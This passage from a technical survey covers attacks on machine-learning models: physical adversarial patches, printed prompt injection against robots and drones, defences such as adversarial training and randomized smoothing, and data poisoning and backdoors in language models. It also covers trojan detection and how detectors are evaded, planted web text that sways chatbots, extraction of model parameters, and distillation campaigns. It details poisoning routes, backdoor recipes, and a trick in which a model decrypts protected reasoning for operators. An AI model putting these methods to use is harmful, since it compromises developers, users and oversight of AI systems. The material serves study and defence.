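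In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed vehicle-roof decals to cause errors in models that process overhead images. They used only colours measured from their own printer and compared each decal with a plain one of the same size. Against detectors in simulation, the plain decals alone produced between half and nine-tenths of the attack's apparent success. The attack worked better against some models that label an image pixel by pixel.

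They also found why it is hard to make one decal work from every view. A printable pattern computed for a single picture erased 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, while one that had to work on every vehicle and from every height erased 3%. When they printed the decal and put it on die-cast model vehicles, it did not fool a detector in any of the 21 usable trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%.

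Robot arms have proved easier targets, perhaps because the camera and patch stay close together. Many now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes an 18-centimetre printed patch, facing the camera, that cut an arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, over 50 trials each. Making a robot do something the attacker chooses is harder than making it fail. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), an arm was told to pick up a toy bee, but a patch on the wall made it take a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 for an earlier method.

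If a model can read text in images, an attacker can mislead it with written words, without computing gradients. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used misleading signs against vision-language models that controlled simulated drones and a real robotic vehicle. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) placed objects such as paper bags, printed with commands, in view of a small ground vehicle. It tested six models, now about two years old, and counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained the intended word, such as "stop". Success rates ranged from 80% to 98%. Such attacks are prompt injection as well as evasion, since the words act as instructions.

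Viewing geometry limits these attacks much more than lighting does. The table gives the range of success rates across the six models for Ling and colleagues' printed text. It also gives success rates for Shrestha and colleagues' decal, which they tested in simulation against a pixel-labelling model to which they had white-box access.

| Condition | Printed text, real vehicle (Ling and colleagues) | Roof decal, simulated (Shrestha and colleagues) |
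|---|---|---|
| Distance | 81–99% at 1 m; 5–36% at 5 m | 69% at 19–30 m; 4% at 50–63 m |
| Angle | 67–99% head-on; 3–31% at 60° | 29% within 10° of overhead; 0% beyond 60° |
| Lighting | 61–100% by day; 55–97% at night | 17% in the morning; 11% in the evening |

Ling and colleagues call their attack highly robust to changes of viewpoint. This is true up to about 20 degrees but not at 60. An attacker can print larger text, and a vehicle driving towards it will eventually get close enough to read it.

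### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change within the limit that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training applied to those worst cases. The training program takes a batch of labelled pictures, runs a few steps of projected gradient descent to alter each one, and adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered pictures correctly. It then repeats this with fresh attacks, because the old ones no longer suit the new parameters. With ten attack steps, each parameter update takes roughly eleven gradient calculations, where ordinary training needs one.

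Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of clean digits and digits altered by their one-step method, which cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at about 86% to 90%, so the gain came from training on the worst cases. However, attacks computed on the original network produced 19.6% errors on the new one, slightly more than attacks computed on the new network itself. The one-step method was evidently missing some of the new network's weaknesses, which is a good reason to use a stronger attack when generating the altered training examples.

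*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The "under attack" column below gives each model's accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test and ℓ∞ limit | Most robust model, clean images | Same model, under attack | Best ordinary model, clean images |
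|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The last column somewhat overstates how much robustness lowers scores, because the best ordinary models often also have better designs. Robust models scored 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on average, depending on the test, than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

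Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often attacks come. If the best ordinary ImageNet model gets every altered picture wrong, the robust model gives more correct answers overall only when attackers alter more than about 16% of the pictures. An owner might choose the robust model at a far lower rate of attack if the altered pictures are the ones that matter, such as those of enemy tanks.

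Adversarial training also provides no proof that a model will resist attack. A good test score means only that the attacks tried failed. A better attack may succeed, as better attacks have against many other defences.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does offer a proof, though of something narrow. *RRISE* (2026) sets out the method, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every number in each copy, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, A. If p_A is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below

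R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the answer. R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 gives 0, 0.9 gives 1.28 and 0.99 gives 2.33. With σ at 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies voting for "truck", the radius is 0.64.

The proof uses the fact that an attacker who shifts the input by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ too. The share of votes for A falls fastest when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. In that case it falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ reverses the conversion made by Φ⁻¹, and it reaches one half exactly when ‖δ‖ equals R. With any other boundary the share falls no faster, so the guarantee holds against every attack within the radius, including those not yet invented.

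The defender can only estimate p_A by sampling, so has to use a cautious lower bound. Even if 100 noisy copies all agree, a bound with a 0.1% chance of error puts p_A at no less than 0.933, which limits the radius to 0.75 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the limit rises to about 1.9. Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 copies to certify each ImageNet picture. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set would take more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time, according to *RRISE*. More noise widens the radius for a given vote, but it hides detail and lowers accuracy.

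Newer methods are designed to avoid the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the model as linear around each input and calculates the effect of the noise directly. It reports certifying nearly ten times as fast, with higher accuracy, but its guarantees depend on how accurate the linear approximation is.

*Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences, argues that certification does not yet amount to security, and a simple calculation supports this. With colour values from 0 to 1, a change of ℓ2 size 0.64 spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph alters each value by less than half a brightness step. A 50-by-50-pixel patch that changes each of its values by 0.5 has an ℓ2 size of about 43, far outside a certified radius of 0.64. Adversarial training against changes of 8/255 per value gives no assurance against such a patch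 either.

Defenders can instead look for the patch and remove it before the detector runs. In tests with printed patches in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, two such filters effectively eliminated the attack. A third, which had done well on digital images, tended to mistake people for patches, which introduced new detection errors.

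## Poisoning and backdoors: corrupting what a model learns

Poisoning corrupts a model before anyone uses it. The attacker tampers with the training data or the training process, so the defender unknowingly trains the fault into the model's parameters. This can save the attacker repeated work, whereas someone who repaints a truck to fool a classifier has to repaint the next truck too.

The crudest attack makes a model worse at everything, for example by mislabelling thousands of training photographs. The owner will probably notice, because the model will do badly on ordinary tests. A targeted attack makes the model wrong about one thing, such as a particular make of lorry, without affecting the rest of its work. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Triggers range from faint patterns in an image to particular words, sentences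 or writing styles, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). The owner can test a backdoored model for months without finding the trigger, which the attacker can use to make the model fail at a chosen moment.

### A problem on two levels

The attacker picks a set of poisoned examples, P, knowing that the defender will train on them together with the clean data, D:

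choose P, of at most k examples, to maximise G(θ*)

where θ* = the θ that minimises the average of J(θ, x, y) over D and P together

The second line is ordinary training, with J as the loss. G measures how well the trained model meets the attacker's goal. For general degradation, G is the error rate on ordinary inputs. For a targeted error, it is the score the model gives the wrong label on the chosen input. For a backdoor, G is high when the model gives wrong answers on inputs with the trigger but still answers correctly without it.

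Here the attacker anticipates the defender's training, which reverses the roles in adversarial training. Poisoning is harder to compute than evasion because each candidate P requires training the model again. Attackers of large models therefore tend to use simple recipes or experiment on a small stand-in model.

Take a network monitor that gives each connection a suspicion score and learns its alarm threshold from 100 benign and 100 hostile examples. The benign scores average 2 and the hostile ones 8, so the monitor sets its threshold midway, at 5. An attacker now slips in twenty examples that score 14, falsely labelled benign. The benign average becomes

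(100 × 2 + 20 × 14) / 120 = 4

and the threshold moves to 6. A hostile connection that scores 5.5 would have raised an alarm before and now passes.

Ten such points would have been enough, but they are conspicuous because they score higher than the average attack. If the defender discards every example labeled benign that scores above 5, the attacker can still get the same connection through but needs 53 points at 4.9. Using the median instead of the average would help more. If the benign scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the twenty points at 14 raise their median only to about 2.25. The threshold then moves to about 5.1, and the monitor still catches the connection.

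A network with millions of parameters can learn a backdoor, which a single threshold is too simple to do. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of trucks with a small yellow square on the door to the training data, all labelled "car". Training reduces the loss on them by making the square count heavily towards "car". Ordinary photographs don't contain the square, so they do little to correct this, and accuracy on them hardly changes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) credits the first such attack on image classifiers to a project called BadNets, in which a simple visual trigger made a model mislabel stop signs. BadNets also showed that a backdoor could persist when the model was adapted to a new task.

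### Routes into the training data

For years researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could edit the training data, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider would make those edits.

LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million captions and the web addresses of the pictures they describe, so anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures. Some of the addresses belong to domain names that have since expired, and whoever buys such a name can serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the collection later. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of the collection, or about 40,000 pictures, and that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the pictures in each of ten collections. Earlier experiments had planted faults in models by poisoning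 just 0.01% of the data, but the attacker in those experiments could also rewrite the captions, which the buyer of a domain cannot do.

Their second method exploits the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers use for training. Each snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can insert false text into an article just before it is copied. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but a correction made after the article is copied doesn't remove the false text from the snapshot.

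Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale collection when they wrote. They warned the maintainers of all ten collections, and six adopted checks that downloaded pictures match the originals.

Developers also buy data. After general training (pretraining), they fine-tune a model for a particular job on a smaller set of examples, which outside contractors often write or label. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an adversary could infiltrate the contractors, but add that there is less research on how practical this would be.

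Reese and colleagues describe a simpler attack, in which someone takes a published model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it under a similar name for others to download. The attacker may not need to train the model. In one experiment they review, researchers edited a language model's parameters directly, using 15 clean examples and a poisoned copy of each, and the trigger often worked nearly every time.

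### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that a poisoner does not need to control a fixed share of the training data. Until recently, most researchers assumed that a fixed share, such as 0.1%, was necessary, which meant that the attack should become harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text.

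The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens, or fragments of text, per parameter, for a total of about 260 billion tokens for the largest models. The other half, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, followed by a fixed trigger string and then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

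Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is, and a text in which every token is picked at random from 50 equally likely ones has a perplexity of 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. By comparison, the paper cites an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining collection.

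In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a published model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. This is probably because, as with the yellow square, clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so adding more does little to undo what the poisoned ones taught.

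The AI Security Institute observes in its own short account, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, that almost anyone can publish such text online. Getting it into a training set is harder. The researchers put their documents there themselves, but a real attacker has to get past any filters the developer uses.

Gibberish is also probably among the easier things to teach, since it takes no skill to produce. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened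 it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested whether a backdoor that triggers harmful behaviour survives later training. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor survived, and on about 93% of test requests containing the trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. The figure was 52% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 0.6 billion, so the attack worked better on larger models. The choice of trigger mattered even more. The trigger in these tests was ordinary-looking text, while a rare string of symbols achieved only 10.5% on the largest agent. Poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on normal tasks.

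Hu and colleagues used far more poison in these tests, 0.1% of the text, or about 100 million tokens. But the attack still succeeded occasionally at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to teach a small model something dangerous, though unreliably. Neither team tested a model near the size of today's leading ones.

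### Text planted for chatbots to find

People are already planting text online to influence chatbots. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a BBC article reposted on SoylentNews, journalist Thomas Germain recounts spending 20 minutes writing a false article on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools then repeated the claim to people who asked. Marketers do the same for money. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* cites a December 2025 study by a marketing firm in which ChatGPT relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time when asked for recommendations.

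Researchers at Cornell University found that 13 words on a site such as Reddit could sway some AI answers, according to Arab48's *دراسة تحذّر من سهولة التلاعب بمخرجات الذكاء الاصطناعي عبر محتوى المستخدمين* (2026). One promotional comment in a Reddit forum was enough to get a restaurant into the AI's recommendations.

Others poison AI systems in protest. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI had 46,000 followers by August 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies.

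Most of this manipulation, which news reports call poisoning, probably works through live web search and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Germain deliberately targeted questions that a chatbot has to look up. A lie planted this way stops working when the page disappears or the search tool ranks it lower, whereas a lie in the training data can stay until someone retrains the model.

Some activists hope to corrupt training data. Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to subtly alter their pictures so that models trained on them learn the wrong thing. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that AI companies filter their data, which makes commercial chatbots hard to poison. Models built for hospitals, banks or government agencies may be easier targets, because they often learn from narrower data with fewer checks.

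### Finding trojans in finished models

The buyer of a finished model usually can't see what it learned from. So in 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began TrojAI, a programme that concentrated on inspecting the model itself. For each round, NIST and its partners prepared a collection of models, planted backdoors in some (about half, in several rounds), and asked research teams to write software that could detect which ones had them. The teams received some of the models for practice. NIST kept the rest on its own machines and ran the teams' software there.

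Each detector returned a probability that a given model had a backdoor. The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, a logarithmic formula often used as the loss in training. A detector that gave a clean model a 0.9 chance of having a backdoor received a penalty of 2.3, and one that gave it 0.999 received 6.9, although both had made the same mistake. Teams put a lot of work into making their software less confident. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

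The teams settled on two main methods. One, weight analysis, uses software that computes statistics on a model's parameters without running the model, and is trained on known examples to recognize which patterns accompany a backdoor. This is quick and works well on small models, but Reese and colleagues found that it becomes less effective as models grow.

Trigger inversion software tries to reconstruct the trigger. It adds a pattern to a batch of clean pictures and uses gradients to adjust the pattern until the model gives all of them the same wrong label, then repeats this for each possible label. Such patterns can fool clean models too, as adversarial patches show, but the pattern that fools a backdoored model is often unusually small or reliable.

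Words can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can, so one team built a program, BAIT, that searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. BAIT tries every token as the first of a response and follows the model's most likely continuations. It recognizes a planted response by the unusually high probability the model assigns to the tokens that follow.

The table gives the best trigger-inversion score that Reese and colleagues report for a selection of rounds.

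| Task of the inspected models | Round | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Labelling images | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Spotting hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Generating text (large language models) | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is limited evidence that detectors would catch other backdoors. The backdoors in that round linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response and worked more than 95% of the time. The testers had also made the models by fine-tuning a published model, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection much easier. When the testers ran the four best detectors on language models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. The comparison used only 12 models, but the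 weakness matters because an attacker who gets many attempts doesn't need a reliable backdoor.

Detectors often did poorly outside the round their teams had built them for, even on other image classifiers. They also raised false alarms over "natural trojans", shortcuts that a clean model learned by accident, such as treating snow as a sign of a tank. Attackers can exploit these shortcuts too, so the alarms aren't wholly false.

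False alarms would matter more outside the competition, where backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose one in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 90 that have a backdoor and 9,990 that don't, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

In its last year the programme worked on removing backdoors, which proved harder. Each repair's score was the share of the trigger's success it eliminated multiplied by the share of the model's ordinary accuracy it preserved. The best method for image classifiers scored above 0.9, while the best language-model entry on the final report's leaderboard scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

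Newer detectors have weaknesses too. One scanner has the suspect model generate text freely, in the hope that it will reproduce a trigger memorised in training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this sampling step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about fictional franchises. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that reads only a model's parameters. The scan recovered part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small language models. When the attacker had adapted to the scan, it recovered no part of the phrase in any of 16 models, and the backdoor still worked every time in at least eight of them.

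### Cleaning the data or inspecting the model

After the attack on the network monitor, the model is the number 6. Nobody could detect the attack from that number, because slightly different clean data could have produced it. But anyone who plotted the training data would see twenty points labeled "benign" at 14. General degradation and targeted errors leave no trigger to find, so defenders have to look for them in the data or test the model on examples they trust. To catch a targeted error, those tests have to include a case the attacker targeted.

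Cleaning the training data cannot stop an attacker who edits a finished model's parameters, and it can miss poison that looks innocent. Reese and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks on image classifiers, in which no single training example looks suspicious. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a language model learned a planted response to a prompt that never appeared in its training text. Inspecting the model might reveal such backdoors regardless of how they were planted, if the inspector searches for the right kind of trigger. TrojAI largely excluded the search for poisoned data, so its scores cover only model inspection.

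A developer can also limit the damage during training, for example by dividing the data among 101 separate models by a fixed rule and using their most common answer. Each poisoned example reaches only one model, so twenty examples can change at most twenty votes. Each changed vote narrows the lead by two at most, so an answer that leads by more than 40 votes is safe whatever the examples contain. This works for small classifiers, but for a large language model, 250 poisoned documents could reach all 101 models, and training enough models to outvote the poisoned ones would be far too expensive.

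## Extraction: learning a model's workings, abilities or training data by querying it

An extraction attack uses a model's answers to infer its parameters, copy its abilities or learn about its training data, without changing the model itself. For example, an attacker may want to know whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, or what the record said. A defence that protects one of these targets may not protect the others.

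### Recovering the parameters

Suppose a company sells access to a model that computes 3x − 2y + 1 from two numbers, and keeps the formula secret. A customer who guesses that the formula is a weighted sum plus a constant needs only three queries to recover it. The input (0, 0) returns 1, which is the constant. The input (1, 0) returns 4, so the weight on x is 3. The input (0, 1) returns −1, so the weight on y is −2. A longer sum takes one query per input number and one more for the constant. If the input were a small photograph, a script could recover the constant and all the weights in an afternoon.

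Returning only a label slows the attacker down, but not by much. The earlier vehicle classifier answers "truck" when length plus twice the height exceeds 9. An attacker who keeps the height at 2 metres and tries lengths between 3 and 7 can halve the remaining interval with each query. Twelve queries locate the boundary, at 5 metres, to within a millimetre. Twelve more at another height give a second point, and the two points determine the boundary line. The attacker still can't tell whether the model compares the sum with 9 or doubles the sum and compares it with 18, but both versions give the same labels.

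Researchers have extended this approach to small neural networks that are linear within each region of the input space, using tiny changes to the input to measure the slopes. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists the reasons such attacks fail on commercial language models. Those models take fragments of text as input, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. They use curved functions and other components that the attacks can't handle, their APIs return outputs of limited precision, and they are orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered this way.

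Carlini and colleagues nevertheless recovered one layer, the last. It turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W × (internal numbers)

W is a table of parameters with one row per token and h columns. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand, and the attack exploits that difference. In a small example, the vocabulary has three tokens and the model has two internal numbers, a and b, which give the tokens scores of a, b and a + b. One prompt produces the scores (2, 1, 3), a second (1, 4, 5) and a third (3, 5, 8). The third list is the sum of the first two, and every later list will also be a combination of them. The attacker concludes that h is 2 without having seen a or b. The same lists reveal W, except that its columns may be mixed together, and further queries cannot undo the mixing.

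No commercial API returned a score for every token. OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could recover the remaining scores by pushing four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside one that stayed there for reference.

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try this on five models. Finding h for a small model called ada cost $1, and recovering its whole last layer cost $4. The figures for the larger babbage were $2 and $12. Finding h for one version of GPT-3.5, then a mainstream product, cost $200. The researchers estimated that recovering its last layer would cost about $2,000 more, but they did not do so, to keep the parameters secure. OpenAI confirmed that every value of h was correct.

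The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it, but OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs. Removing the bonus feature outright would have hurt customers who used it legitimately, for example to constrain what a model writes. Forbidding its use together with reported probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

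### Identifying and recovering training records

Membership inference is an attempt to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its HIV clinic's patients and sells access to the model. An employer has a copy of one man's ordinary medical file, which doesn't mention HIV. If the employer finds that the file was in the training data, the employer learns that the man has HIV.

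Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss on a record is evidence that the record was in the training data. If a hospital's model gives the right answer for one patient a score of 0.98, the loss is about 0.02. Similar patients outside the training data might typically score 0.70, a loss of about 0.36. But an easy case would score 0.98 even if the model had never seen it, so a careful attacker trains stand-in models, some with the patient's record and some without, and checks which group the hospital's model resembles. The attack tends to work best on unusual records and on models trained for many passes over a small dataset.

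Data reconstruction recovers the contents of a training record. A language model that has memorised a document may continue it word for word when an attacker supplies the opening lines. An attacker who lacks the opening can have the model generate thousands of passages and use a membership test to separate the memorised ones from the invented ones. An attacker can also recover a short secret by guessing. If a training email contained a six-digit door code and the API reports probabilities, the attacker can check which of the million possible codes the model gives the highest probability.

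Differential privacy limits both attacks by limiting how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε and δ have different meanings from those used for evasion. The privacy parameter is ε, and a smaller value means more privacy. δ is an allowance for rare failures, which designers usually set far below one divided by the number of records. If both were zero, the data could not influence the model, so the model would learn nothing.

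The parameter ε limits how sure the employer can become that the file was in the data. If he starts out thinking it equally likely that it was or wasn't, then, leaving δ aside, nothing he does with the model can make him more than e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure that it was. That limit is 52.5% when ε is 0.1 and 73% when ε is 1. When ε is 10 it is 99.995%, which is a very weak guarantee, though a real attacker may end up much less certain than that. The guarantee applies per record, so a patient with ten records under an ε of 1 has only the protection of an ε of 10.

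To train a neural network this way, the training program computes a separate gradient for each example, shrinks any that exceeds a set length, and adds random noise to their sum before each step. Both changes reduce accuracy. The same tradeoff between privacy and accuracy arises when a hospital publishes the number of patients who have a disease. It can add noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is one patient when ε is 1 and ten when it is 0.1. An error of ten hardly matters if 5,000 people have the disease, but it makes the figure useless if twelve do. Models trained this way also tend to lose the most accuracy on rare cases, and people with rare conditions are often the easiest to single out by membership inference.

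### Copying abilities by distillation

Someone who wants a rival product doesn't need the original's parameters. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If T(x) is the teacher's answer to input x, and φ (phi) stands for the student's parameters, the student's training program looks for the φ that

minimises the average over x of J(φ, x, T(x))

Distillation trains a student model in the ordinary way, but on a teacher model's answers instead of human labels. These answers can contain more information than labels. If the teacher scores a picture 0.90 for truck, 0.07 for car and 0.03 for tank, the student also learns that this truck looks a little like a car. Commercial language models mostly return only text, so people distilling them collect a great deal of it. They particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because it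 shows the student how to reach the answer. They can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts.

*Model Distillation*, a UK government explainer, notes that models with hundreds of billions of parameters are expensive to run, and AI companies regularly distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The US government objects to distillation without permission.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American AI models. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), says the six have taken billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The models include versions of Anthropic's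 Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

Most of the alleged methods are ways of buying access without being recognised. The companies use "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They spread requests over cloud providers and other intermediaries, and their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They also test the quality of the answers to detect when a provider has started sending them worse ones.

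The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because a huge campaign shows how much a company wants the data but not how much worse its models would be without it. Some of the dates are also wrong. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither can have contributed to the original R1, which came out in early 2025. The agencies have a better case for calling DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, if DeepSeek did get much of its data this way, because the figure leaves out the cost of that data.

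Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the signs that the agencies tell providers to look for, including accounts that run day and night in a pattern unlike a person's, new subscriptions that hit their usage limit immediately, groups of accounts that act in sync, and sudden changes in identifying details.

The agencies also advise providers to share such signs with cloud companies and each other, because a campaign spread over ten services may look harmless on each. For suspected distillers, they suggest varying the style of answers, limiting the depth of reasoning, or quietly switching the account to a weaker model. They also suggest adding noise to outputs under differential privacy. This is probably their least useful suggestion, because differential privacy hides individual records but preserves the general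 patterns a distiller wants.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Much of the public evidence comes from the companies whose models the distillers copied. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June the company wrote to two senators about Alibaba. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* reports that the letter cited 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven Chinese companies and reported much larger numbers. The table shows the five companies for which it gave counts.

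| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day stretch |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day stretch |
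| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 per account. A provider could hardly miss that rate, which is one request per account every 100 seconds around the clock. Moonshot's traffic was harder to spot because it came to fewer than six requests per account per day. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic writes that Moonshot presented Claude's answers to those customers as the work of its own model, Kimi, and kept at least some of them for training.

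Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence. In February it had described some of its grounds for such judgements, including request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and timing that matched MiniMax's product plans. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic gains if governments act against its competitors. However, the agencies also name five of the seven companies that Anthropic accuses.

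Several of the campaigns aimed at reasoning that the provider had hidden. To avoid storing a model's reasoning between requests, OpenAI encrypts it and gives the encrypted block to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that operators copied such blocks into other conversations and asked a model there to decrypt them. The model has access to the contents, so the operators didn't have to break the encryption. Anthropic describes Moonshot and DeepSeek using the same trick with the references that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning.

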